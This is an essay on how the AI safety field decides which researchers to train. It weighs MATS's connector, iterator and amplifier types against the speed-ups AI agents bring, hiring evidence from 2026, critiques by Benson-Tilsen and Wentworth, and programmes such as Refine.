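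Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect on their own work. People who used the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and framing of the company's staff survey, and warned that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

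Even if some staff did part of their work 12 times as fast, the company might only double its pace. If writing and running code takes half of a project's time, and agents make that half 12 times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 of its original time, or about 54%, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. About 92% of that time goes to choosing questions, designing experiments, judging results and coordinating people. Speeding up coding further would hardly help, so an employer would gain more from someone who speeds up the other steps. This fits both forecasts, since connectors and amplifiers each work on some of those steps.

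In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that agents are much less capable in practice than benchmarks suggest. Internal data from OpenAI and Google show that agents handle much shorter tasks in messy, real work than forecasters had projected. At OpenAI, the length of task that agents completed 80% of the time also grew more slowly from June to October than projected. Naam used hardly any data from Anthropic, the only company METR studied. Their findings are compatible if agents have greatly accelerated well-specified work and helped less with the rest.

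Some forecasts have been too low. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The post also cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. If Todd is right, agents could take over much of a connector's work before connectors become more valuable.

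### Do senior staff gain more from AI tools?

Until then, someone has to catch the agents' mistakes. Employers told MATS in late 2025 that senior engineers used AI tools far more effectively than juniors. Experienced engineers notice when an agent has designed code badly and tell it what to change. Juniors often accept the code as it is, and the team later has to rewrite it because nobody can maintain it. Organisations therefore expected to want fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years.

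A hypothetical example shows how much this depends on the quality of the agents. Suppose a feature used to take a senior engineer five days and a junior ten, and an agent cuts both to one day. One in ten of the senior's features and half of the junior's later need a rewrite, which takes a senior five days. Including rewrites, the senior's features now take 1.5 days on average and the junior's take 3.5. That makes the senior 3.3 times as fast and the junior 2.9 times, though the junior may sincerely report a tenfold gain because someone else does the rewriting. If better agents reduce the share of features that need a rewrite to 2% for the senior and 10% for the junior, the senior becomes 4.5 times as fast as without agents and the junior 6.7 times.

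For ordinary programming, the employers' finding may already be out of date, because agents improved a lot during 2026. It was also only their impression, since MATS didn't compare the code that juniors and seniors produced. Kidd gave The Cognitive Revolution a reason to expect the opposite in some cases: the tools are too new for anyone to have long experience with them. A 23-year-old who uses them every day may be better with them than someone who has spent 15 years in a job without them.

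The finding is more likely to last in research. Software often fails visibly, while GPT-6 Astra's mistaken conclusion looked like a valid result. To catch the mistake, a researcher had to wonder why so many answers were missing, and people usually learn to ask such questions by making similar mistakes. A fair test would be to give junior and senior researchers the same open problem, with and without agents, and have someone else check their conclusions.

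### Who should direct the agents?

Kidd described managing AI systems as part of the management ability iterators need to develop, which makes it sound like an amplifier's skill. Some of the work is similar, since somebody who directs 50 agents has to divide a problem into parts, notice when two agents are duplicating work and decide which results deserve attention. But agents don't need career advice or persuading to drop a favourite idea. The operating system project also suggests that a model can do much of the dividing and checking itself.

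Agents also make some coordination failures less expensive. If two agents duplicate an afternoon's work, the team loses some computing time, which may cost less than a meeting to prevent the overlap. A laboratory short of chips would care more about this waste, and might want an amplifier to decide which teams get chips.

The scarce skill in directing agents is judging which results to believe. Suppose five iterators each used to produce one result a week, and now each produce 20 with agents. If each result takes an hour to check, the team needs 100 hours of checking a week, which is two and a half full-time jobs. Someone who plans well but can't spot a flawed experiment would lead the team to wrong conclusions faster. Directing agents therefore mostly requires an experienced iterator's skills, at least while agents judge results as poorly as they did in Epoch's tests.

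Amplifiers keep the work that involves other people. Agents can produce evidence that a model is dangerous, but somebody still has to persuade a company's product team to delay a launch, or explain the evidence to a government. Five researchers with 50 agents each may also disagree more often about what to do next, because they reach each decision sooner. Kidd's forecast is most convincing for organisations whose results depend on other institutions acting.

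### How beginners would learn taste

Agents are taking over the experiments through which beginners have usually developed research taste. The newsletter Latent Space reported on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called the model the automated AI research intern he had wanted. An employer with such a system has less reason to hire a human intern, and in five years may have nobody ready to check the system's work.

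Agents could also help beginners learn faster. Someone who runs one experiment a week can compare about 50 predictions with results in a year. With agents that run five a day, the same number takes ten working days. The beginner would have to write down a prediction before each run and explain every surprise before starting the next, because otherwise they would only read the agents' reports without practising. A training programme could also give beginners agents' reports with known errors, such as the one about the missing answers, and ask them to find the errors.

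Running experiments with agents would teach people to design experiments and judge results sooner than it would teach them to choose an agenda, because an afternoon's run can't show whether a question was worth two years of work. If employers want people who can do both, as the connector forecast implies, agents may shorten the apprenticeship by less than the increase in experiments suggests. Beginners would still need to debate their ideas with experienced people, and there were already too few of them in late 2025.

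Training programmes are better placed than employers to pay beginners to learn by doing work that an agent would finish in an hour. A company loses money on this, whereas a fellowship exists to teach. But a fellowship that judges people by their papers can fail to notice that they aren't learning to make research decisions, since a beginner with good agents may now produce a respectable paper without making many of the important decisions in it.

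### Signs from hiring in 2026

Neither forecast period has ended. The employers' two-year forecast runs until late 2027, and Kidd's forecast of a year or two runs until January 2027 or January 2028. Employers and MATS made conflicting statements during 2026.

In a comment under the later interview report, its author said that AI companies still wanted iterators but admitted that AI would largely replace iterators' skills within a few years. The companies were looking for people closer to a mixture of connector and iterator, or at least for iterators with "extreme research taste". This gave MATS early support for the connector forecast, though from a group that already believed it. The comment also fits what agents could do by late 2026, since people with that mixture of skills would handle the questions and judgements that agents handle badly.

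Kidd's forecast also has some support. Kidd saw strong demand for amplifiers at larger companies in February 2026, and MATS has a new track for founders and generalists. But Kidd runs MATS, so the track partly reflects the same belief as the forecast. Anthropic's interpretability team had no open management posts in January 2026, though it should have been among the first to notice if agents were already making managers the scarcest people.

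The change in how employers test applicants is clearer than any change in which types they hire. By January 2026, some companies let applicants use AI in coding interviews because employees would use it constantly in the job. MATS still checked for AI use in its coding tests. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS was considering tests that allowed it, but that these were harder to design and mark. MATS's newer assessments of research taste will matter more if anybody can get an agent to write the code.

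Public evidence slightly favours the connector forecast, mainly because of what agents still do badly rather than because employers have started hiring connectors. Job adverts in 2027 could easily give the opposite impression, because connectors seldom find work through them. Comparing the forecasts fairly will require counting new agendas and the people working on each, as well as vacancies.

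## Does employer demand show what the field needs?

Even a complete count of vacancies and agendas wouldn't show how many connectors AI safety needs, because employers could be wrong about what would make AI safe. The argument for training few connectors is roughly that employers and funders already have more good ideas than people to test them, so they seldom ask for connectors, and that testing those ideas is a promising way to make AI safe. The conclusion is that another researcher will usually do more good by testing an existing idea than by looking for a new one, so training programmes should concentrate on iterators.

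yams and colleagues didn't go this far. They noted that interviewees disagreed about what the field would need later. One of them wrote in the comments that readers should give priority to iterators and amplifiers for at least a few months, not conclude that the field would never need another connector. But the interviews did help to persuade MATS to favour iterators. By late 2025, MATS was treating demand and need as separate questions, and thought that training people to set agendas might be worth more to the field than training more people to work on existing ones.

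### Asking a company how many chief executives it wants

One reader of the 2024 report thought that asking organisations how many connectors they needed was a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wanted. A company with a chief executive doesn't want a second, but new companies still need people to run them. Suppose 40 small organisations each pursue their founder's agenda, and all tell an interviewer that they don't need a connector. If the number of organisations grows by a quarter in a year, ten more people will have to come up with agendas, though no hiring manager will have asked for them.

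That doesn't mean the field is short of connectors, since most people who would like to run a company probably shouldn't. Investors turn many of them away, and funders play that role in AI safety. The funders MATS interviewed wanted fewer speculative new agendas. The comparison with chief executives therefore leaves open whether funders judge new agendas well.

Funders may be missing very little. Kidd told Haimes that smaller funders such as Longview Philanthropy try to fill the gaps left by Coefficient Giving but find it very hard to identify any. However, funders can choose only among the proposals they receive.

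Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment researcher who favours theory, suggested in the comments under the 2024 report why some proposals might never reach funders. Benson-Tilsen assumed that funders mostly rely on people they trust, and that opinions about what matters spread through thousands of small conversations. If nearly all those conversations are about existing agendas, a talented young person who wants three years to think about alignment from scratch will expect to be refused and won't apply. Funders will then see hardly any such people and conclude that there is nobody to fund. Benson-Tilsen acknowledged that these assumptions could be wrong.

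The people giving advice also overlap. Kidd said that MATS had modelled its mentor selection committee on the experts whom Coefficient Giving consulted. The committee helps choose the mentors, who help choose the participants. Coefficient Giving liked this system and gave MATS more money. Kidd denied that Coefficient Giving picks the research, and said it now trusts MATS to choose mentors without consulting the funder. Still, if funders, mentors and employers all say that the field needs iterators, they may partly be repeating the opinions of the same few dozen people.

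MATS does make room for less popular work. It rejected about 80% of the 275 people who applied to be mentors for the summer of 2026. By Kidd's rough account, it accepted the 10% whom about 30 advisers rated highest, rejected the bottom 40%, and chose the rest from the middle half, partly to include agendas it thought deserved a boost. These figures imply that MATS accepted about 55 mentors, about half of them from the middle group.

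In 2022, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, thought that the people who first explained the alignment problem would end up with a fairly small share of the credit for solving it, because most of the remaining technical work would be empirical. She compared them to company founders, who tend to own about 10% of their companies once those companies have grown large. But if connectors did 10% of the good while making up 2.5% of the staff, each would contribute more than four times as much as an average colleague.

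### When more of the same stops helping

One reader raised diminishing returns, using interpretability as an example. If 100 people already work on it, they have probably made most of the easy discoveries, so another iterator may add little. The reader said hiring more might still make sense if very capable AI is close and the field needs usable results quickly.

One of the MATS authors replied that the reader's figure of 100 should be a few orders of magnitude higher. Even two orders of magnitude would make it 10,000, more than the few thousand researchers in the whole field. The author compared AI safety to physics just after relativity, when, according to a line attributed to Paul Dirac, second-rate physicists could do first-rate work. The field was young and growing fast, with a huge backlog of experiments.

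How promising a new agenda must be to justify moving researchers to it depends on how fast returns diminish. Suppose the value of an agenda grows with the square root of the number of people working on it. A hundred people on one agenda produce 10 units of value. If 50 of them move to a new agenda, the 50 who stay produce about 7.1. The 50 who move need to produce only 2.9 to keep the total at 10, which they can do if the new agenda is 41% as promising as the old one. If returns haven't started to diminish, the new agenda has to be at least as promising as the old one.

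Neither side measured the returns. But if the MATS author was right that a mixed team of seven would outdo thirty iterators, then additional iterators soon add little without direction or management. A large backlog of good experiments can make connectors look unnecessary, but somebody had to think of the ideas behind those experiments.

### Searching where the light is

Benson-Tilsen's main objection was that the field does the work that is easiest. Researchers prefer problems that offer quick feedback, publishable results and colleagues, and employers then hire for those problems. Benson-Tilsen called this "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. If so, even a perfect record of hiring would show only what people need to keep working on the same problems.

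Benson-Tilsen argued that the people at the front of a field, despite their mistakes, are the best judges of what newcomers should do only if they know how to turn effort into progress. An architect with a sound design can say how many bricklayers a building needs, but if the design is unsound, the project may need a better architect first. Benson-Tilsen believed that, at least a couple of years earlier, nearly all alignment experts would have agreed that their plans wouldn't work.

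Kidd replied that the 2024 report described the jobs and funding that existed, not those that ought to exist. By "talent needs" the team had meant openings that could use talented people. Benson-Tilsen had taken the phrase to mean what the world needs, and accepted that this was a misunderstanding. The team changed the title and added a warning that there were few opportunities for theorists whose work didn't build on current methods. Kidd thought misleading newcomers about this would help nobody.

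Kidd also said that MATS had interviewed supporters of theoretical work and funded some of it, including Kosoy's mathematical theory of learning and Wentworth's research. MATS wanted to support more, but experienced mentors were especially scarce. Kidd encouraged anyone who disliked the state of the job market to found an organisation, publish a concrete agenda, mentor people or lobby funders.

This answers the complaint about the report but not the one about the field. Another commenter asked whether anybody's main job was to work out which research jobs should exist, and doubted that anyone at Open Philanthropy had the time. Employers can describe their vacancies accurately, MATS can train people to fill them, and funders can support both, without anyone deciding that this is the right research. The commenter worried that organisations with the same incentives and measures of success would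 all fail in the same way.

Commercial incentives may add to the problem. Another critic estimated that more than half of AI safety talent works at frontier AI companies, and thought that these companies' incentives affect how hard the whole field thinks alignment is.

Part of this dispute is about people outside the three types. Benson-Tilsen mostly wanted support for theorists and philosophers who might never design an experiment. A field could have plenty of connectors and still neglect this kind of theory and philosophy.

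### Wentworth's postmortem and Kidd's reply

*The Field of AI Alignment*, which Wentworth published in December 2024, makes a similar charge against most of the field and opens with the same story about the drunk and the streetlight. Wentworth had hoped that alignment would develop shared questions and methods and then progress much faster, but by then that hope was "basically dead".

Wentworth gave an example of how a field can drift towards easy problems without anyone intending it. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check. She learns why the problem is hard, realizes she is getting nowhere, and moves into technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a judge find the truth. He produces some simple but tangible results and feels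 he is making progress, so he stays.

A few years of this can change who remains in a field. Suppose equal numbers of people start on hard and easy problems, and each year half of those on hard problems and a tenth of those on easy ones give up. After four years, about 6% of the first group and 66% of the second remain, so only about 9% of the remaining researchers work on hard problems. If MATS interviewed them about whom to hire, it would hear mostly from people like Bob.

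Kidd replied that Wentworth was far too confident about both examples. Objections to these approaches usually describe a worst case, and a method can fail in the worst case but still work on the AI systems people actually build. Kidd compared this to the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. No known fast method solves every case, but there may be one for a restricted set of cases. Kidd also cited published experiments on debate, which the researchers would never have run if they had accepted the theoretical objections as final. In those experiments, more persuasive models led to more truthful answers.

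Kidd also claimed that iterators can do theoretical work, playing both builder and breaker before they test an idea, and that new research directions often emerge when people iterate on old ones. Nanda's change of direction at DeepMind fits the second claim, since he based it on experimental results. Kidd thought the field's best fundamental insights came mostly from other disciplines, such as economics and evolutionary biology, and not from the brilliance of the best physics postdocs, though Kidd would still welcome a chance to produce more researchers like von Neumann.

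This defence of iterators partly supports the case for connectors. Kidd wrote that alignment most lacks people who can turn theoretical arguments about how a method would fail into experiments on the most capable models. By the 2024 definition, this is a connector's work. If employers expect good iterators to do it, some of the demand for connectors is counted as demand for iterators, and the low ranking of connectors is weak evidence of how much of this work the field needs.

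Some people whose work Wentworth admired also thought the essay went too far. Wentworth had praised ILIAD, an alignment conference, as one of the few places where research was going in the right direction. One of its organisers shared some of Wentworth's worries but found blanket dismissals of mainstream research silly. The organiser thought research on debate was vitally important and that frightening demonstrations of what AI can do had probably influenced policy, even if they weren't deep science.

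### Paralegals, lawyers and better ideas

Haimes's friend had complained about training paralegals instead of lawyers. Kidd answered partly with the stricter definition of iterators, but also pointed out that even people applying to work with Nanda propose original hypotheses. MATS requires fellows to write a research plan halfway through the programme, explaining which danger from AI they want to reduce and how their project would help. The plan counts heavily towards whether a fellow can stay for the extension.

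The comparison is also unfair to iterators because no formal requirement stops them from proposing an agenda, as Nanda and Hendrycks show. A paralegal needs a separate qualification to become a lawyer, however much paralegal work they do. Still, the comparison fits some people employers would call iterators, including the one or two alumni whose research skills had disappointed Haimes.

The friend may also have been complaining about proportions. A law firm with excellent paralegals would still be in trouble if it had too few lawyers. Kidd again answered by pointing to the backlog of ideas that laboratory leaders report, including leaders whom Kidd considers typical connectors.

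These leaders are well placed to know how many experiments are waiting, but they are less reliable judges of whether the field needs different ideas. Most of them lead laboratories because other people accepted their ideas. A new iterator would help them, while a new connector might compete with them for staff and money. Even an honest leader probably believes in their own agenda, or they would have dropped it.

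Kidd asked critics who say that all the existing ideas are bad and that the field needs radically new ones, "how will you know it when you see it?" Kidd suspected that their general arguments against current approaches could rule out any approach. Funders can't tell a promising newcomer from a confused one if critics are unable to describe what would count as a better idea.

Benson-Tilsen gave a partial answer in 2024. Theorists can argue that any solution must deal with a certain problem, or that nothing with a certain feature will work, and then check whether a research project even tries to meet that requirement. If such arguments are right, they can narrow the search, though they don't identify a solution. People who disagree about the requirements will reject different ideas.

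A new idea is easier to recognise if it leads to an experiment, and Benson-Tilsen and another commenter came close to designing one. One of Benson-Tilsen's theoretical concerns is that a mind may develop new ways of thinking that its observers don't recognise. The other commenter asked whether this concern could produce a testable prediction. Benson-Tilsen imagined a mind that doesn't explicitly understand probability but keeps playing gambling games and predicting simple physical systems. An observer with access to only some of its internal activity would try to detect it starting to reason about probability before it could do so explicitly. The other commenter wanted to see research of this kind, but thought the project too large for a pilot.

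The two of them did a connector's work in that exchange, though neither was hired to do it. Benson-Tilsen didn't necessarily recommend running the study and still preferred theory. The commenter suspected that funders would be more willing to support philosophical or mathematical work shown to predict experimental results. If so, a connector who turned a few such theories into cheap tests could help theorists get funding and would give Kidd something to recognise.

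### Refine and later attempts to train connectors

In 2022, Shimi ran Refine, a programme hosted by the startup Conjecture, to produce the kind of new ideas that critics wanted. It paid five people for three months to develop new conceptual approaches to alignment. Shimi wanted to make the field's research more varied, so participants had to find their own direction instead of joining a mentor's project.

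Shimi judged Refine mainly by whether it had led to genuinely new directions, and was disappointed. A commenter who had discussed the programme with Shimi thought this standard was a little harsh. The commenter argued that even a perfectly run programme would rarely produce a new direction, and that its most common success would be a variation on an existing approach. Benson-Tilsen preferred to ask whether established alignment thinkers believed the participants were on their way to promising directions. Good signs would be that the participants were resourceful, came up with many ideas, discarded the bad ones and didn't avoid the hard parts of the problem.

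Benson-Tilsen's standard could give an answer sooner, but it relies on established thinkers, who may favour ideas like their own. Shimi's standard avoids that bias only if people can agree on what counts as new.

By either standard, Refine was too small to show whether connectors can be trained. If each participant had a 5% chance of finding a valuable new direction, the chance that all five would fail is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77%. Even if each had a 20% chance, all five would fail about a third of the time. At a 5% success rate, a programme would need 59 participants to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

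Benson-Tilsen also thought that three months was too short, because conceptual research takes about ten times as long to get going, which would mean two and a half years. The other commenter agreed that three months was clearly too little, but warned that a longer programme would put more responsibility on its organisers, who would have to be confident that participants weren't getting less done than they would have elsewhere.

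Kidd suggested that doctorates could provide this time, since they often offer several years of funding and a supervisor. Benson-Tilsen worried that students would learn to please their academic field, and that professors might promise more freedom than they would give. Benson-Tilsen knew about a dozen people on a list of academics interested in existential safety, and expected only one or two of them to be happy supervising truly exploratory work. Kidd doubted that money alone would be enough, since a talented newcomer with a stipend but no mentor, useful feedback or access to advanced models might achieve little.

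In the same discussion, Kidd offered to consider funding a new version of Refine through Manifund, a platform where selected people give out grants. Kidd has also funded PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. The program is closer to Kidd's description of connectors, as people who carry ideas between disciplines, than it is to Refine. Its fellows arrive with theory to apply, whereas Refine's participants had to develop a new approach in three months.

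Ngo tried something closer to Refine within MATS. Most of the projects at a 2025 MATS poster session seemed fairly shallow to Ngo. Ngo thought mentors who wanted their fellows to think deeply were working against the fellows' interests, because finished projects do more for a career. For the next group, Ngo chose people who seemed happy to spend the whole programme thinking, without feeling they had to produce something to show employers.

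Ngo modeled the fellowship on a 2017 internship with the researcher Owain Evans, three months spent mostly thinking about AI safety. The internship led to a few blog posts, and Ngo believes it encouraged deeper thinking later, though it is hard to say how much. The fellowship's effect may be just as hard to assess, because if a fellow starts an important research agenda in 2030, nobody will be able to say for certain whether the fellowship led to it.

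Opportunities like this seem to be rare. One person who was new to AI and had no doctorate or programming experience wanted to apply to MATS to think, write and have their ideas challenged until they had a thesis worth pursuing. They found it very hard to identify a mentor who offered this, because most seemed to want help with specific hypotheses. An employer looking for iterators would reasonably reject this applicant, and so would most programmes that train people for those employers.

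### Disagreements about facts and about difficulty

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. Lab leaders could list the experiments they would run if they had more staff, and independent researchers could judge how many are worth running. MATS could check how many alumni who began as iterators had started new research agendas five years later. If many had, Kidd would be right that new directions emerge from old ones, and the field could get many of its connectors by training iterators well. If hardly any had, the complaint about paralegals would be much stronger.

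Other disputes depend on how hard alignment is. Benson-Tilsen doesn't think today's language models are minds, and so expects studies of them to reveal little about the AI systems that could become dangerous. Kidd thinks the first very powerful AI systems will probably be built from such models, and hopes that a mixture of imperfect methods can make an early system safe enough to help align later ones. More vacancies or better interviews wouldn't show which of them is right.

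The commenter who discussed experiments with Benson-Tilsen doubted that anyone could yet know where the difficulty lies. They compared the field to climbers planning for the hardest part of a mountain before reaching base camp. They argued that what looks hard from a distance may turn out to be easy, so it makes sense to try many simple things and follow up any surprises. Benson-Tilsen replied that much current research isn't heading for the mountain at all.

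People who accept the same hiring data can still recommend opposite training programmes if they disagree about how hard the problem is. Suppose an iterator's work is useful only if some existing approach can succeed. Someone who thinks the chance of this is 90% will value the iterator 18 times as highly as someone who thinks it is 5%.

In early 2026, people still disagreed about how hard alignment is. One reader praised *How hard a problem is alignment* as one of the best attempts to reconcile stark pessimism about alignment with the features of current AI that make others guardedly optimistic. After talking to Kidd in January 2026, the host of The Cognitive Revolution concluded that even the best-informed people disagreed so much that the only position anyone could confidently defend was to support a range of research bets.

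A range of bets would include some people looking for new research agendas, even if no employer asks for them. If one in 20 succeeds, about 60 people would be enough for a good chance of at least one success. That is only 3% of the 2,000 or more research fellows expected in 2026, about the same as the share of connectors in the hiring requests that MATS heard. But if each of the 60 needs two and a half years and an ordinary fellowship lasts three months, the 60 would need nearly a third as many months of funding as 2,000 ordinary fellows.
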